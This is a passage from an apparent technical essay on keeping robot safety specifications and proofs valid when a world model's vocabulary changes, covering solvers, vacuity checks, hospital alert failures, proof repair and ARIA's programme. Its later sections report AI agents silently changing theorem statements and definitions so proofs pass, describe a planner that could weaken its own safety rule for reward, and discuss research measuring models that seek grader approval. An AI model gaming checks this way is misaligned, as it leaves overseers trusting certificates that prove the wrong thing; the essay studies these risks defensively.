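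Rewritten records can hide a mistake in the correspondence, however, such as the earlier one that matched flashpoints to the boiling-point column. If the laboratory robot's engineers use that match to convert both the rule and the records, turpentine's flashpoint of 95°F is recorded as its boiling point. Because that number is below 100, the faulty rule bans turpentine from the burner, just as the old rule did. It is safer to keep raw recordings, such as camera images and scanned labels, and have each model interpret them separately.

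Past records also lack many of the cases that matter most, because the robot was following the old rule when it made them. If it never took a flammable liquid near a flame, its records satisfy both the "never" rule and a mistranslation in which no liquid is flammable. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions' atomic predicates as well as their final results. A recording of turpentine in the storeroom satisfies both versions, but engineers can use it to check whether both count turpentine as flammable.

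### What a clean run of random cases supports

Suppose the two versions disagree on a proportion $p$ of the cases the robot will meet. The chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent random cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. They credited it to Hanley and advised using it when $n$ is above 30.

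The table applies it to a robot that moves 200 containers a day, with each move counted as one case.

| Cases without a disagreement | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence | Time to collect the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 41 years |

Even if the original and translated specifications agree on all 300 test cases, they could still disagree twice a day in use. The 95 percent confidence level means that a translation that disagrees with the original on 1 percent or more of cases would pass a 300-case test at most about 5 percent of the time.

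The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same mix as future cases. Three hundred moves of the same bottle are closer to one case than to 300. A simulator could produce three million cases in much less than 41 years, but the limit would then apply to the simulator's mix of liquids, which may differ from the laboratory's.

### Searching for a case on which the versions disagree

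Software can also search for a disagreement directly. Researchers have done this for about two decades with access-control policies, the rules about who may read or change data. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, describe an early version. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are true of the requests that the old and new policies allow, a solver looks for a request that satisfies either of these formulas, as *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out:

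$$P_1\wedge\neg P_2 \qquad\qquad \neg P_1\wedge P_2$$

If the solver finds no request on which the two policies differ, they are equivalent. Otherwise it returns such a request. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the request comes from someone who is both an author and a reviewer at a conference. They want to read a paper that the organisers have assigned to them, but they have a conflict of interest. A programmer could easily forget to test that combination.

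For two world models, the solver also needs the correspondence. With $P$ as the old hazard predicate, and $P'$ and $R(t)$ as before, the search has two parts:

$$\text{Missed hazard:}\quad s\in R(t)\wedge P(s)\wedge\neg P'(t)$$

$$\text{Added hazard:}\quad s\in R(t)\wedge\neg P(s)\wedge P'(t)$$

Engineers should run the searches for missed and added hazards separately, because only a missed hazard makes the translation unsafe. If the old "flammable" is translated as "Categories 1 and 2", the solver will find a missed hazard, such as a liquid with a flashpoint of 80°F. With "Categories 1 to 3", it will find only added hazards. A tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes a similar distinction by reporting whether a new set of policies is equivalent to the old one or more permissive.

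If the search covers every possible state and finds no missed hazard, that proves there are none. This checks for missed hazards more directly than the proof obligations for a theory morphism, which depend on what the old axioms included. But not every rule suits a solver. The AWS tool works on Cedar, an access-control language whose designers restricted it so that a solver can analyse any policy correctly (*Cedar*, 2024). A specification that uses a neural network to recognise flammable liquids would be much harder to search.

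The software that applies a rule may also contain errors that a proof about the rule would miss. Hicks reports in *Cedar* that the language's developers run millions of automated tests comparing the working code with a formal model of it.

### Cases on either side of a boundary

If a solver can't handle the rule, engineers can still choose test cases near every threshold in the old and new definitions. This table shows such cases for three translations of the old "flammable", with mistakes in bold.

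| Flashpoint | Old rule | "At or below 100°F" | Categories 1 and 2 | Categories 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.3°F | flammable | flammable | flammable | flammable |
| 73.4°F | flammable | flammable | **not flammable** | flammable |
| 99.9°F | flammable | flammable | **not flammable** | flammable |
| 100.0°F | not flammable | **flammable** | not flammable | **flammable** |
| 140.0°F | not flammable | not flammable | not flammable | **flammable** |
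| 140.1°F | not flammable | not flammable | not flammable | not flammable |

Six cases expose all three errors. Random sampling could easily miss the "at or below" mistake, which affects only liquids with a flashpoint of exactly 100°F. If flashpoints were recorded to a tenth of a degree and spread evenly from 0°F to 200°F, about one liquid in 2,000 would have that value, and 300 random cases would miss it 86 percent of the time.

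Boundary tests do not measure how often a mistake will matter. A laboratory might have no liquid with a flashpoint of exactly 100°F, or it might use one every day, so engineers also need its stock records. Counting possible cases does not measure this frequency either. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) mentions Quacky, a tool that counts how many requests a policy permits, but a rare request adds as much to the count as a common one.

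Engineers can also only test the boundaries they know about. The six cases above would not reveal that a translation had dropped OSHA's stricter rules for heated liquids, because they vary the flashpoint but not the liquid's temperature.

### Translating the rule back

People who know the old vocabulary can check a translation more easily if someone turns it back into the old terms. Suppose an engineer translates "flammable" as "Categories 1 to 3", and a colleague who has not seen the original translates that back. Apart from differences due to temperature rounding, the colleague should get "flammable, or combustible in Class II". The rule's owners can then see immediately that the new version covers more, even if they have never read OSHA's new categories.

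The colleague who translates the specification back should work from the definitions, not from the engineer's table. If the table confuses flashpoint with boiling point, using it in both directions restores the original wording and hides the error. A difference between the original and the back-translated version also needs investigation, because the mistake may have been made while translating back.

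### Rules that pass because their condition is never true

A rule can pass a verifier's check without constraining anything. The standard example is "every request is eventually acknowledged", where the diamond means "at some later point":

$$\Box\,(\mathit{request}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{acknowledged})$$

A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula even if it cannot acknowledge one. Beer and colleagues called this vacuity in their work on hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites their report that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

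In their definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything at all without changing the result. To test the example, engineers replace "acknowledged" with "false". If the formula still passes, no request ever occurs. For the robot's "never" rule, they can replace $\mathit{NearIgnition}(x)$ with "true", which leaves

$$\Box\,\forall x\;\neg\mathit{Flammable}(x)$$

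If this also passes, the robot never handles anything that the model counts as flammable.

Wright and colleagues found a vacuous rule when they plotted the activity of all 201 alerts in the Boston hospital's system. The rule was an alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Somebody had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status by accident, without specifying which sex or status to match. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so the alert could not fire. The malfunction lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts.

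A vacuity check would have caught the fault in the lead alert, but not the one in the amiodarone alert, because patients with the old code still triggered that alert. To catch it, the hospital would have had to run the check separately on patients who started the drug after the code changed, because the condition "has code 40" was never true for them.

An empty category can also make a rule fire too often if the category appears under a negation. Another of the hospital's alerts recommended drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were *not* already taking one. A separate drug-classification service began reporting that no drug belonged to the relevant class, so every heart patient looked untreated. The alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users complained almost immediately, whereas the missing amiodarone reminders had gone unreported for years.

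Some vacuous passes are harmless, as when a rule about flammable liquids passes because the laboratory has none. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, which suggests that the "always" in Beer and colleagues' report does not hold generally. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* shows that, under the original definition of vacuity, adding variables to a model can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. If a pass becomes non-vacuous after a split, engineers should therefore find out why before treating the change as an improvement.

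Commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent for the handwritten checks and test suites used to decide whether many AI agents have completed a task.

### Watching how often each rule fires

A definition can change again after testing, so hospitals have tried to detect broken alerts from their firing rates. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. An expert picked out 21 suspicious patterns from graphs of the alerts. On investigation, four were malfunctions, eight had legitimate explanations, and nine remained unexplained.

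One of the four resembled the amiodarone case. An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin checked for a dummy entry in the list of drugs, and it stopped working for most doctors when pharmacy staff added the real entry. It had fired roughly 60 to 100 times a month before the change, and it fired fewer than 10 times a month afterward.

Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, which flag a count that is unusually far from the average, or a long run of counts on the same side of it. The charts could be applied to 19 of the patterns that the expert had considered suspicious, and they flagged 18 of them. They also flagged 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal. The reported sensitivity of 95 percent measures agreement with the expert, not the share of real malfunctions caught. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions.

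Slow declines call for different detection methods from sudden drops. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical models on four alerts with known faults. They report that five of the models detected the failure of the lead alert and the remaining one detected the amiodarone failure. Four alerts give little basis for choosing a model, but the results suggest using more than one.

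Firing rates also change when nothing is wrong with a rule. Kindler and Martinson (2024), in *Detecting atypical alert behavior through statistical process control*, investigated the alerts that varied most on their control charts and found all of them working correctly. They still conclude that the charts are effective for identifying malfunctions, which seems too strong given that they found none. At the Mayo Clinic, firings of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, report that a technical review found no error in the alert's logic.

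Engineers testing a robot's rule should count how often each predicate is true as well as how often the rule stops the robot. A well-behaved robot may almost never trigger the rule, so they would learn little from seeing zero stops. If the count of flammable containers handled falls from 40 a week before an update to zero afterwards, something has probably gone wrong.

### Running both versions side by side

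Engineers can compare the versions on live cases by letting one control the system while the other runs silently. Hospitals often test new alerts this way. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes three alerts for emergency patients who might need palliative care. Before launch, the alerts ran unseen for four weeks and fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that fired 1,866 times in the five days after its launch. Clinicians dismissed it 91 percent of the time, and the organisation withdrew it within 10 days. A silent trial would probably have revealed the volume before launch.

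The trial has to last longer than any delay built into the rule. A three-month parallel run would not have exposed the amiodarone fault, because no patient with the new code could have triggered the reminder in less than a year.

If the two versions of the specification disagree while the robot is working, it should take an action only if both allow it. Similarly, a medical reminder system should show a reminder if either version would. This approach can fail when a rule both requires and forbids actions, as with the waste liquid and the solvent drum. The robot then needs a safe default, such as leaving the container closed and calling someone.

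A person then has to find out why the versions disagreed, because the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The new rule allows turpentine near a flame | Correct it and repeat all the tests |
| Known approximation | The new rule bans kerosene because it bans all of Category 3 | Keep the rule, and record how often this gets in the way |
| Different readings of the same scene | One model reads a label as "turpentine" and the other as "thinner" | Check the container and repair the faulty classifier |
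| A doubtful old rule | The old rule allows warm diesel near a flame | Ask the rule's owners whether to change it |

Testers should keep every case permanently and rerun it on later revisions. After a correction, the count of cases that reveal no error restarts from zero, because the earlier cases tested a different translation.

Even after a successful trial, engineers may not be able to switch versions in the middle of a shift. A monitor that checks a rule about past events usually stores only what that rule needs. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) proves that a running monitor cannot change to a new rule that has to distinguish two histories the old rule treats as the same. Suppose the old monitor records only that the robot has poured solvent into a beaker, but the new rule depends on whether the solvent was acetone or ethanol. The new monitor would have to run from the start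 of the shift, or the robot would have to begin again with a clean beaker.

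## Renewing proofs after the specification is rewritten

A translated specification that has passed its tests still has no certificate, because the old certificate covers only the old rule in the old model. How much of the old proof engineers can reuse depends on how they changed the model's variables.

### What an old certificate still proves

The easiest parts of a proof to keep are the lemmas, or intermediate results, that don't depend on anything that changed. If a laboratory redefines its categories of liquid, a proof that the robot's arm always stops within 10 cm remains valid as long as the arm's variables and the rules for its motion stay the same. Software can find such lemmas by tracing which definitions each one uses.

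*ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that does this tracing for people who review statements in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. It stores each reviewer's decision with fingerprints of the statement and of the definitions behind it. Changing a definition reopens the review of every theorem that uses it, but changing notation does not. On 229 pairs of consecutive revisions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool reopened 118 of 12,898 simulated decisions (just under 1 percent). Consecutive revisions are usually small, though, whereas redefining "flammable" would affect every theorem about fire.

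Proofs about the changed variables need more work. One common kind of certificate is a barrier function, which gives each state $s$ a number $B(s)$ such that

$$B(\text{start})\le 0 \qquad B(\text{hazard})>0 \qquad B(s')\le B(s)\ \text{ for every step } s\to s'$$

A robot that starts at or below zero never rises above it, so it never reaches a hazard. Take the split of "solvent" into acetone, xylene and ethanol, with $a$ again turning new states into old ones. Then

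$$B'(t)=B(a(t))$$

is a barrier function for the exact translation of the rule, provided that every starting state and every step of the new model corresponds to one in the old model. The engineers have to prove only this correspondence, and can leave $B$ alone even if it is a large neural network. The proof fails if, say, acetone vapour spreads further in the new model than any solvent's vapour could in the old one. They then need a new certificate.

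A merge is harder. If the new model records only categories, the safe translation keeps everything in Category 3, including kerosene, away from flames. A robot that used to carry kerosene past burners now breaks the rule, so no certificate can exist until its behavior changes. Even a robot that never did this may need a new proof, because the old proof may have relied on flashpoints that the model no longer records.

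The unsafe translation is the easiest to certify. If the new rule bans only Categories 1 and 2, it bans nothing that the old rule allowed, so most of the old argument still applies. Anyone who chooses a translation by how quickly it can be certified will tend to choose the one that lets the robot carry turpentine to a flame.

### Repairing proofs when a type is rearranged

When a change only rearranges information, software can convert the old proofs. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) describes PUMPKIN Pi, a tool for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The tool works on types, which are kinds of data defined by the basic ways of building their values, called constructors.

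Suppose the old model's burner has two constructors, *Lit* and *Off*, and the new model has a single constructor, *Burner*, which takes "true" or "false". Ringer and colleagues repaired proofs after a change of exactly this form. The engineer tells their tool that *Lit* corresponds to *Burner(true)* and *Off* to *Burner(false)*. This makes the two types equivalent, meaning that functions can convert values of either type to the other and back without loss. The engineer also supplies matching rules for reasoning by cases. A proof about all burners covers *Lit* and *Off* in the old model, and *Burner(true)* and *Burner(false)* in the new one.

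The tool then takes the detailed proof that Coq has stored and replaces each old constructor and case rule with its counterpart. After simplification, the proof no longer mentions the old type, so the engineer can delete that type. The tool then turns the proof into a suggested script of commands that people can read and maintain. Coq checks the new proof, so a bug in the tool cannot make Coq accept a false theorem.

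Editing the script directly would be much harder. In another example, swapping the two constructors of the list type breaks a short proof about reversing lists. The proof's commands have 720 possible orders, and even the right order fails unless the arguments of some commands also change. PUMPKIN Pi repaired this proof along with the rest of Coq's standard list module.

Ringer and colleagues report eight case studies.

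| Change | Example | Did the tool save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a length to a type | Lists become vectors that record their length | Yes: it took hours to write proofs that had been too hard by hand |
| Fix that length | Vectors of one particular length | Yes: hours, after days of struggling by hand |
| Name the parts of a tuple | Verification of an internet encryption protocol at the company Galois | Yes, after an initial investment in learning the tool |
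| Reorder constructors | A small programming language | No: the old script would also have worked |
| Add a constructor | The same language with a new kind of term | Not yet |
| Replace constructors with a true-or-false value | As for the burner | Yes: minutes, on a small example |
| Reorder assumptions | Two assumptions swap places | Not yet |
| Change how data is built | Unary numbers become binary | About the same as by hand |

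The result for adding a constructor is disappointing, because world models often gain new kinds of object, such as spray cans. The researchers treated the new type as the old type plus the extra cases, so old functions kept their behaviour and only the new cases needed attention. This is the right way to divide the work, but it produced a very large number of cases and inefficient code.

Moving proofs from unary to binary numbers caused a different difficulty. A unary number is zero or the successor of another number, and Coq can confirm many equations about such numbers just by calculating. The same equations about binary numbers may need proofs. The engineer has to supply those proofs and mark where the old argument uses the equations.

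A repaired proof can also be valid but about the wrong burner state. Matching *Lit* with *Burner(false)* gives an equivalence too, and Coq would accept every repaired proof. But if the new sensor software reports "true" for a lit burner, the robot's rule would then protect liquids from burners that are off. Ringer and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on what the engineer intends.

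### Splits and merges without a one-to-one match

Plante, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, work out exactly which changes this method covers. The two types must share a common set of building operations. Unary and binary numbers qualify because both can be built from zero by repeatedly adding one. If $\gamma$ is a program's instructions for zero and for adding one, and $\varphi$ converts old numbers to new ones, then

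$$\mathrm{fold}_{\text{old}}\,\gamma=\mathrm{fold}_{\text{new}}\,\gamma\circ\varphi$$

where "fold" means applying the instructions to a whole number, step by step. The engineer keeps $\gamma$ and runs it on the new type, which gives the same answers. Plante and colleagues also show that the method does not need univalence, an axiom under which equivalent types are equal. Univalence contradicts Lean's logic, so this result makes a version for Lean possible.

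Splitting "solvent" into three chemicals means the old and new values no longer match one to one. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023) extends PUMPKIN Pi to such cases by letting several values count as equal. In its simplest example, two whole numbers count as equal if both are even or both are odd, which makes the numbers equivalent to "true" and "false". An engineer could similarly count acetone, xylene and ethanol as equal, so that the new type matches the old one.

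Every function in the repaired proof then has to be "proper", meaning it gives equal results for values that count as equal. For example, "Is it a solvent?" is proper, but "How fast does it evaporate?" is not. For the merge into Category 3, turpentine and paint thinner would have to count as equal. The old predicate "flammable" is true of one and false of the other, so it is not proper, and this method cannot repair a proof that depends on it. The new vocabulary can express a predicate exactly when the predicate is proper, so better proof tools cannot recover distinctions that a merge has removed.

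*Trocq* (Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi, 2023) presents a more flexible Coq tool, which transfers proofs along relations that may be weaker than equivalences and avoids univalence where possible. Transfer in general can leave the old type in place and add a conversion function, as $B(a(t))$ does for the barrier function. This is a good way to get a certificate quickly, but after twenty revisions the certificate might depend on twenty old models, and engineers would probably want to replace the chain with a repaired proof.

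### Proof repair by language models

Language models can attempt any proof, including one that needs a new idea after variables are merged. However, much of this research uses "repair" to mean correcting a faulty proof rather than updating one after definitions change. Each of the 127 problems in *ProofRepairBench* gives a model an incorrect proof and an error message, with no change to any definition. Success on such problems is only indirectly relevant to renewing a certificate.

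In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the proofs from verified programs and asked AI agents to restore them without changing the code or specifications. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents completed 75 to 85 percent of 75 separate tasks. When the researchers removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents completed only 29 to 47 percent of 17 modules.

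In 33 of the separate tasks, the agent had to prove that one step of a protocol preserves a set of conditions. Engineers need this kind of proof when they add an action to a world model, since the proofs for the other actions may still hold. At least one agent solved each of these tasks. Results on the modules better indicate how agents would handle a change like OSHA's, which would break many proofs at once, though newer models would probably score higher.

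The number of broken proofs can exaggerate the work needed to repair them. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, reorganised small Lean programs without changing what they computed, then rechecked the old proofs. After changes such as moving code into a helper function, 4.3 percent of the proofs supplied with the benchmark and 13 to 27 percent of those written by specialised AI provers still worked. But changing a single name fixed 51 of 54 eligible failures among the supplied proofs and 58 of 85 among the AI-written ones.

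An old proof may add little if a model can write a new one. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra with and without the old proofs on twelve updates to short functions. The model succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and in 10 of 24 without them. The whole difference came from one component, and it disappeared when the model received, in both conditions, some technical information that the old proof had revealed, so the old proof seems to have been useful there as documentation.

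### ARIA's plans for versioned models and proofs

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to make this kind of maintenance routine. Its first director, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had described part of the idea a year before it began. *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023) calls for a "meta-ontology", a general framework that could hold "all necessary ontologies and adapters between them". An adapter would translate, for example, a model with smooth motion into a more general one that also allows sudden jumps.

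ARIA's call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), made this a requirement for version control. Small changes to a component should lead to small changes in the whole system and "require only incremental changes" to certificates. The barrier function for split solvents meets this requirement because the engineers add just one conversion function and one proof. But a merge can make the old certificate useless, even if the edit to the model looks small.

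The programme has changed considerably since then. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded theory projects. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a November 2025 post on mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reported that all but a few of the theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could pursue their own work. It said the remaining effort would go into software for programming with category theory, a general theory of building systems from parts, and example applications. Baez wrote as an outside observer and apologised for any errors.

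In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on training machine-learning systems and moved the money to tools, because general AI progress was faster than ARIA had expected. The thesis still describes the meta-ontology as an aim.

Two of the planned tools would help with changes of vocabulary. The first would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, merge people's edits at that level, and identify the constraint violated when two edits conflict. For example, the two bridging axioms about old-flammable liquids were each harmless alone but had a false consequence together. Ordinary version control would accept both if they were on different lines, but a structured merge could detect that together they contradict the stored flashpoint of diesel.

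The second would require a proof for some changes to the database, so every stored theorem would be true if the checker and axioms are sound. Checking would be incremental, so the software would not have to recheck everything when a fact is added. This would keep engineers from updating the robot's model and leaving an outdated certificate attached to it, but they could still write a bad definition, such as one that limits "flammable" to Categories 1 and 2.

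Some of the theory exists, including work by Plante and colleagues that ARIA partly funded. The thesis presents structured merging and proof-carrying changes as design goals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Cheap proofs and the statements they prove

Formal proof used to take an enormous amount of work. Ringer and colleagues report that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took more than 20 person-years. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026, and that a Lean version was ready the next day. AI agents have also worked on large software proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many copies of Claude Code working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating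 system.

These cases are good evidence that re-proving can now take little effort when the statement to be proved is settled. For 35 years, mathematicians had agreed on what the local smoothing conjecture meant. A rule about flammable liquids has no such agreed statement after its categories change, and writing one is harder to automate than re-proving. *SWE-Proof* (2026) attached formal specifications and proofs to 500 real software problems, and it names writing the specification as the main unsolved challenge. Checking proofs also still takes computing time, which the xv6 team had to keep monitoring because slow checks delayed every later change.

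Agents also prove more when they can choose what their proofs are about. In one task in *Vero* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 proved all 109 required properties when the test let it write its own program, but only 81 of the same properties when it had to use the program supplied. An agent with similar freedom over a world model could define "flammable" in a way that makes the safety proof easy.

Agents have made changes of this kind without permission. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that a language model silently altered statements to make them easier to prove. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), researchers used a model to complete proofs about a two-tank system. They later compared the result with their original outline and found changes to definitions, assumptions and claims. Isabelle had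 correctly accepted the result, because the new proofs established the new statements.

The simplest defence is to stop agents from editing the statements. *CAPRI* (2026) accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that the agent changed nothing outside the permitted region. ProofPatch can lock a statement in a similar way, and in 344 runs with an AI agent it accepted no changes to locked statements.

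When the world model's variables change, the specification has to change too, so engineers cannot lock the old one. They can translate the specification, test the translation, lock it, and only then let agents look for proofs. If the agents find no proof, they should report the failure instead of changing the definition of the hazard, since the robot may be breaking the rule.

Engineers can review some statements less carefully than others. In the xv6 project, agents also wrote specifications for individual functions, and if two of these did not fit together, the proof of the top-level theorem would fail. No further proof would expose a mistake in the statement of the top-level theorem itself. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), on verifying a program that manages computer memory, places the main risk in definitions, theorem statements and the boundaries of the specification.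 Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For the laboratory robot, these specifications and assumptions include the "never" rule, the definition of $\mathit{OldFlammable}$ and the correspondence between old and new states. An agent could renew the certificate after every revision and still carry forward a mistake in any of them.

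## Whether AI systems can be trusted to translate safety specifications

A proof checker lets engineers use an AI system's proofs without trusting the system. ARIA based a 2026 call for cybersecurity projects on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", a line repeated in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The premise holds up well for proofs. Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

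The translation of a rule has no such checker. A language model could draft a translation in seconds, but it might get it wrong because it lacks the skill, or because its training rewarded something other than a correct translation even though it has the skill. A more capable model would probably fix the lack of skill, but if it had the wrong aim, it would still make mistakes and they would be harder to find.

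### Translating English into temporal logic

The most detailed recent figures on how well AI systems translate specifications come from tests that start with English. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven versions of the language model Qwen on translating English into signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to operators such as "always" and "at some point". The test used 500 requirements from a set that domain experts wrote for driver assistance, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes.

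The two best models translated about 89 percent correctly in one attempt. Ye and Yin then added a feedback loop of up to ten rounds. In each round, software turns the formula back into English, a user compares the result with what they meant, and the model revises the formula if the user objects.

One requirement was that a projector's blackout blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model wrote

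$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}\ \mathit{closed}$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" and the numbers are seconds. In English this came back as the blind being closed at some point within 300 seconds. The user replied that being closed for an instant was not enough, and the model changed $\mathbf{F}$ to $\mathbf{G}$, which means "throughout". The user never had to read a formula.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the model learned only that its formula was wrong, and not why.

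| Model | One attempt | With feedback | Told only "wrong, try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 89.9% |

Extra attempts alone barely helped the stronger models. Nearly all of their improvement came from the content of the corrections, so someone who knows what the rule means has to notice when the formula means something else.

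Feedback also has limits. The 3B model failed on a requirement for a delivery robot that combined a waiting period, a pickup window, a delivery deadline and a speed limit. It first read 15 minutes as 15 seconds and left out most of the rule. It had corrected the waiting period by the fourth round, but then returned the same incomplete formula until the tenth, even though the user kept listing what was missing.

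In the main experiment a language model played the user, so the "with feedback" figure is the share of formulas that this automated judge accepted. Ye and Yin had experts audit 634 accepted formulas, and 629 were correct. That is a good result for a single requirement, but a specification has many. If 100 rules each had that error rate independently, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 55 percent.

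A smaller trial with human participants tested each model on 40 requirements. Participants accepted a formula in 92.5 to 100 percent of sessions with the four strongest models. Ye and Yin acknowledge that acceptance doesn't prove the formula matches the requirement, because participants see only the English restatement.

Incomplete requirements probably caused some of the errors in the first attempts. In 43 of the 500 requirements (8.6 percent), the English left out something the formula needed, such as a threshold or a time limit. A model that translated every complete requirement correctly and every incomplete one incorrectly would score 91.4 percent, not far above the best result.

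### Tests with a formal language at both ends

The laboratory robot's engineers start from a formula in the old vocabulary, so they already have the thresholds and time limits that English tends to omit. Their difficulty is the meaning of the atomic predicates, which the feedback loop hardly tests. Suppose a model carries the "never" rule over to OSHA's new categories without changing the word "flammable". The English restatement would be "no flammable liquid is ever near a source of ignition". The rule's owners would accept it because that is what they asked for, and the robot would then not carry kerosene. To catch this, the software would have to replace every predicate with its definition before producing the English, so that the owners would read "no liquid with a flashpoint up to 199.4°F" and question it.

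The experiments on OCL constraints also started from English. Dao and colleagues had language models translate between class models and database schemas in a round trip. Both notations were formal, but the language models were translating definitions, so no rule had to keep its meaning. Language models are also used for ontology matching, which is closer to re-expressing a specification because both vocabularies are formal. But a matcher usually pairs one term with another. At best, it would report that the old "flammable" overlaps Category 3, and someone would still have to write the exact condition or choose an approximation.

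So none of these results measures how well language models translate a safety rule between two formal vocabularies. Such a test would be easy to score. Researchers could take pairs of world models with a known correspondence, ask a language model to translate the old rules, and use a solver to search for states where a rule and its translation disagree. They would count hazards the translation misses separately from those it adds.

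Checking whether the translated rule passes verification would be a poor substitute for this count, since a vacuous rule passes easily. *Spec-Harness* (2026) is one attempt to assess AI-written specifications on more than whether they pass verification.

Ye and Yin tested how well language models judge whether a formula matches an English sentence, using 400 cases labeled by experts. Two models that compared the formula with the English directly agreed with the experts 92.8 and 94.4 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 99.5 percent, or 398 cases, when three models worked from a translation of the formula back into English. This is encouraging for automated review, but the cases concerned operators, numbers and time limits more than changes in what a word covers.

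### A planner that rewrites its own rule

If the AI system that plans the robot's movements also translates the safety rule, its plans must pass a rule that it wrote. A lax translation such as "Categories 1 and 2" would let more of them pass.

If developers reward the AI system for the number of certified deliveries the robot completes, training will strengthen whatever translation habits raise that number, including any that weaken the specification. This can happen even if the system doesn't want anything. Other rewards have their own side effects.

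| What training rewards | Translation of the old "flammable" that scores best |
|---|---|
| Certified deliveries | "No liquid" |
| Avoiding missed hazards, with no penalty for added ones | "Every liquid" |
| Agreement with the old rule on 50 bottles from the storeroom | Any formula that is right about those 50 |
| Approval by expert reviewers | Whatever the reviewers believe is right |

Engineers can avoid the first of these problems by giving the translation to a separate system whose training never depends on the robot's deliveries. They would probably train that system on reviewers' approval, since nobody has a complete list of correct translations. This works as long as the reviewers are right, but experts make mistakes. OSHA's staff, for example, overlooked the boiling-point condition when they compared Category 1 with the old rule. A translator would have corrected this mistake if it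 aimed for accuracy, but repeated it if it aimed for the staff's approval.

### Evidence that training can teach models to please their grader

In most training examples, these two aims produce the same answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training.

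To measure this dependence, they changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the model's users or developers prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the code has feature $f$ when the grader $G$ supposedly wants it and the other party $D$ doesn't, the measure is

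$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

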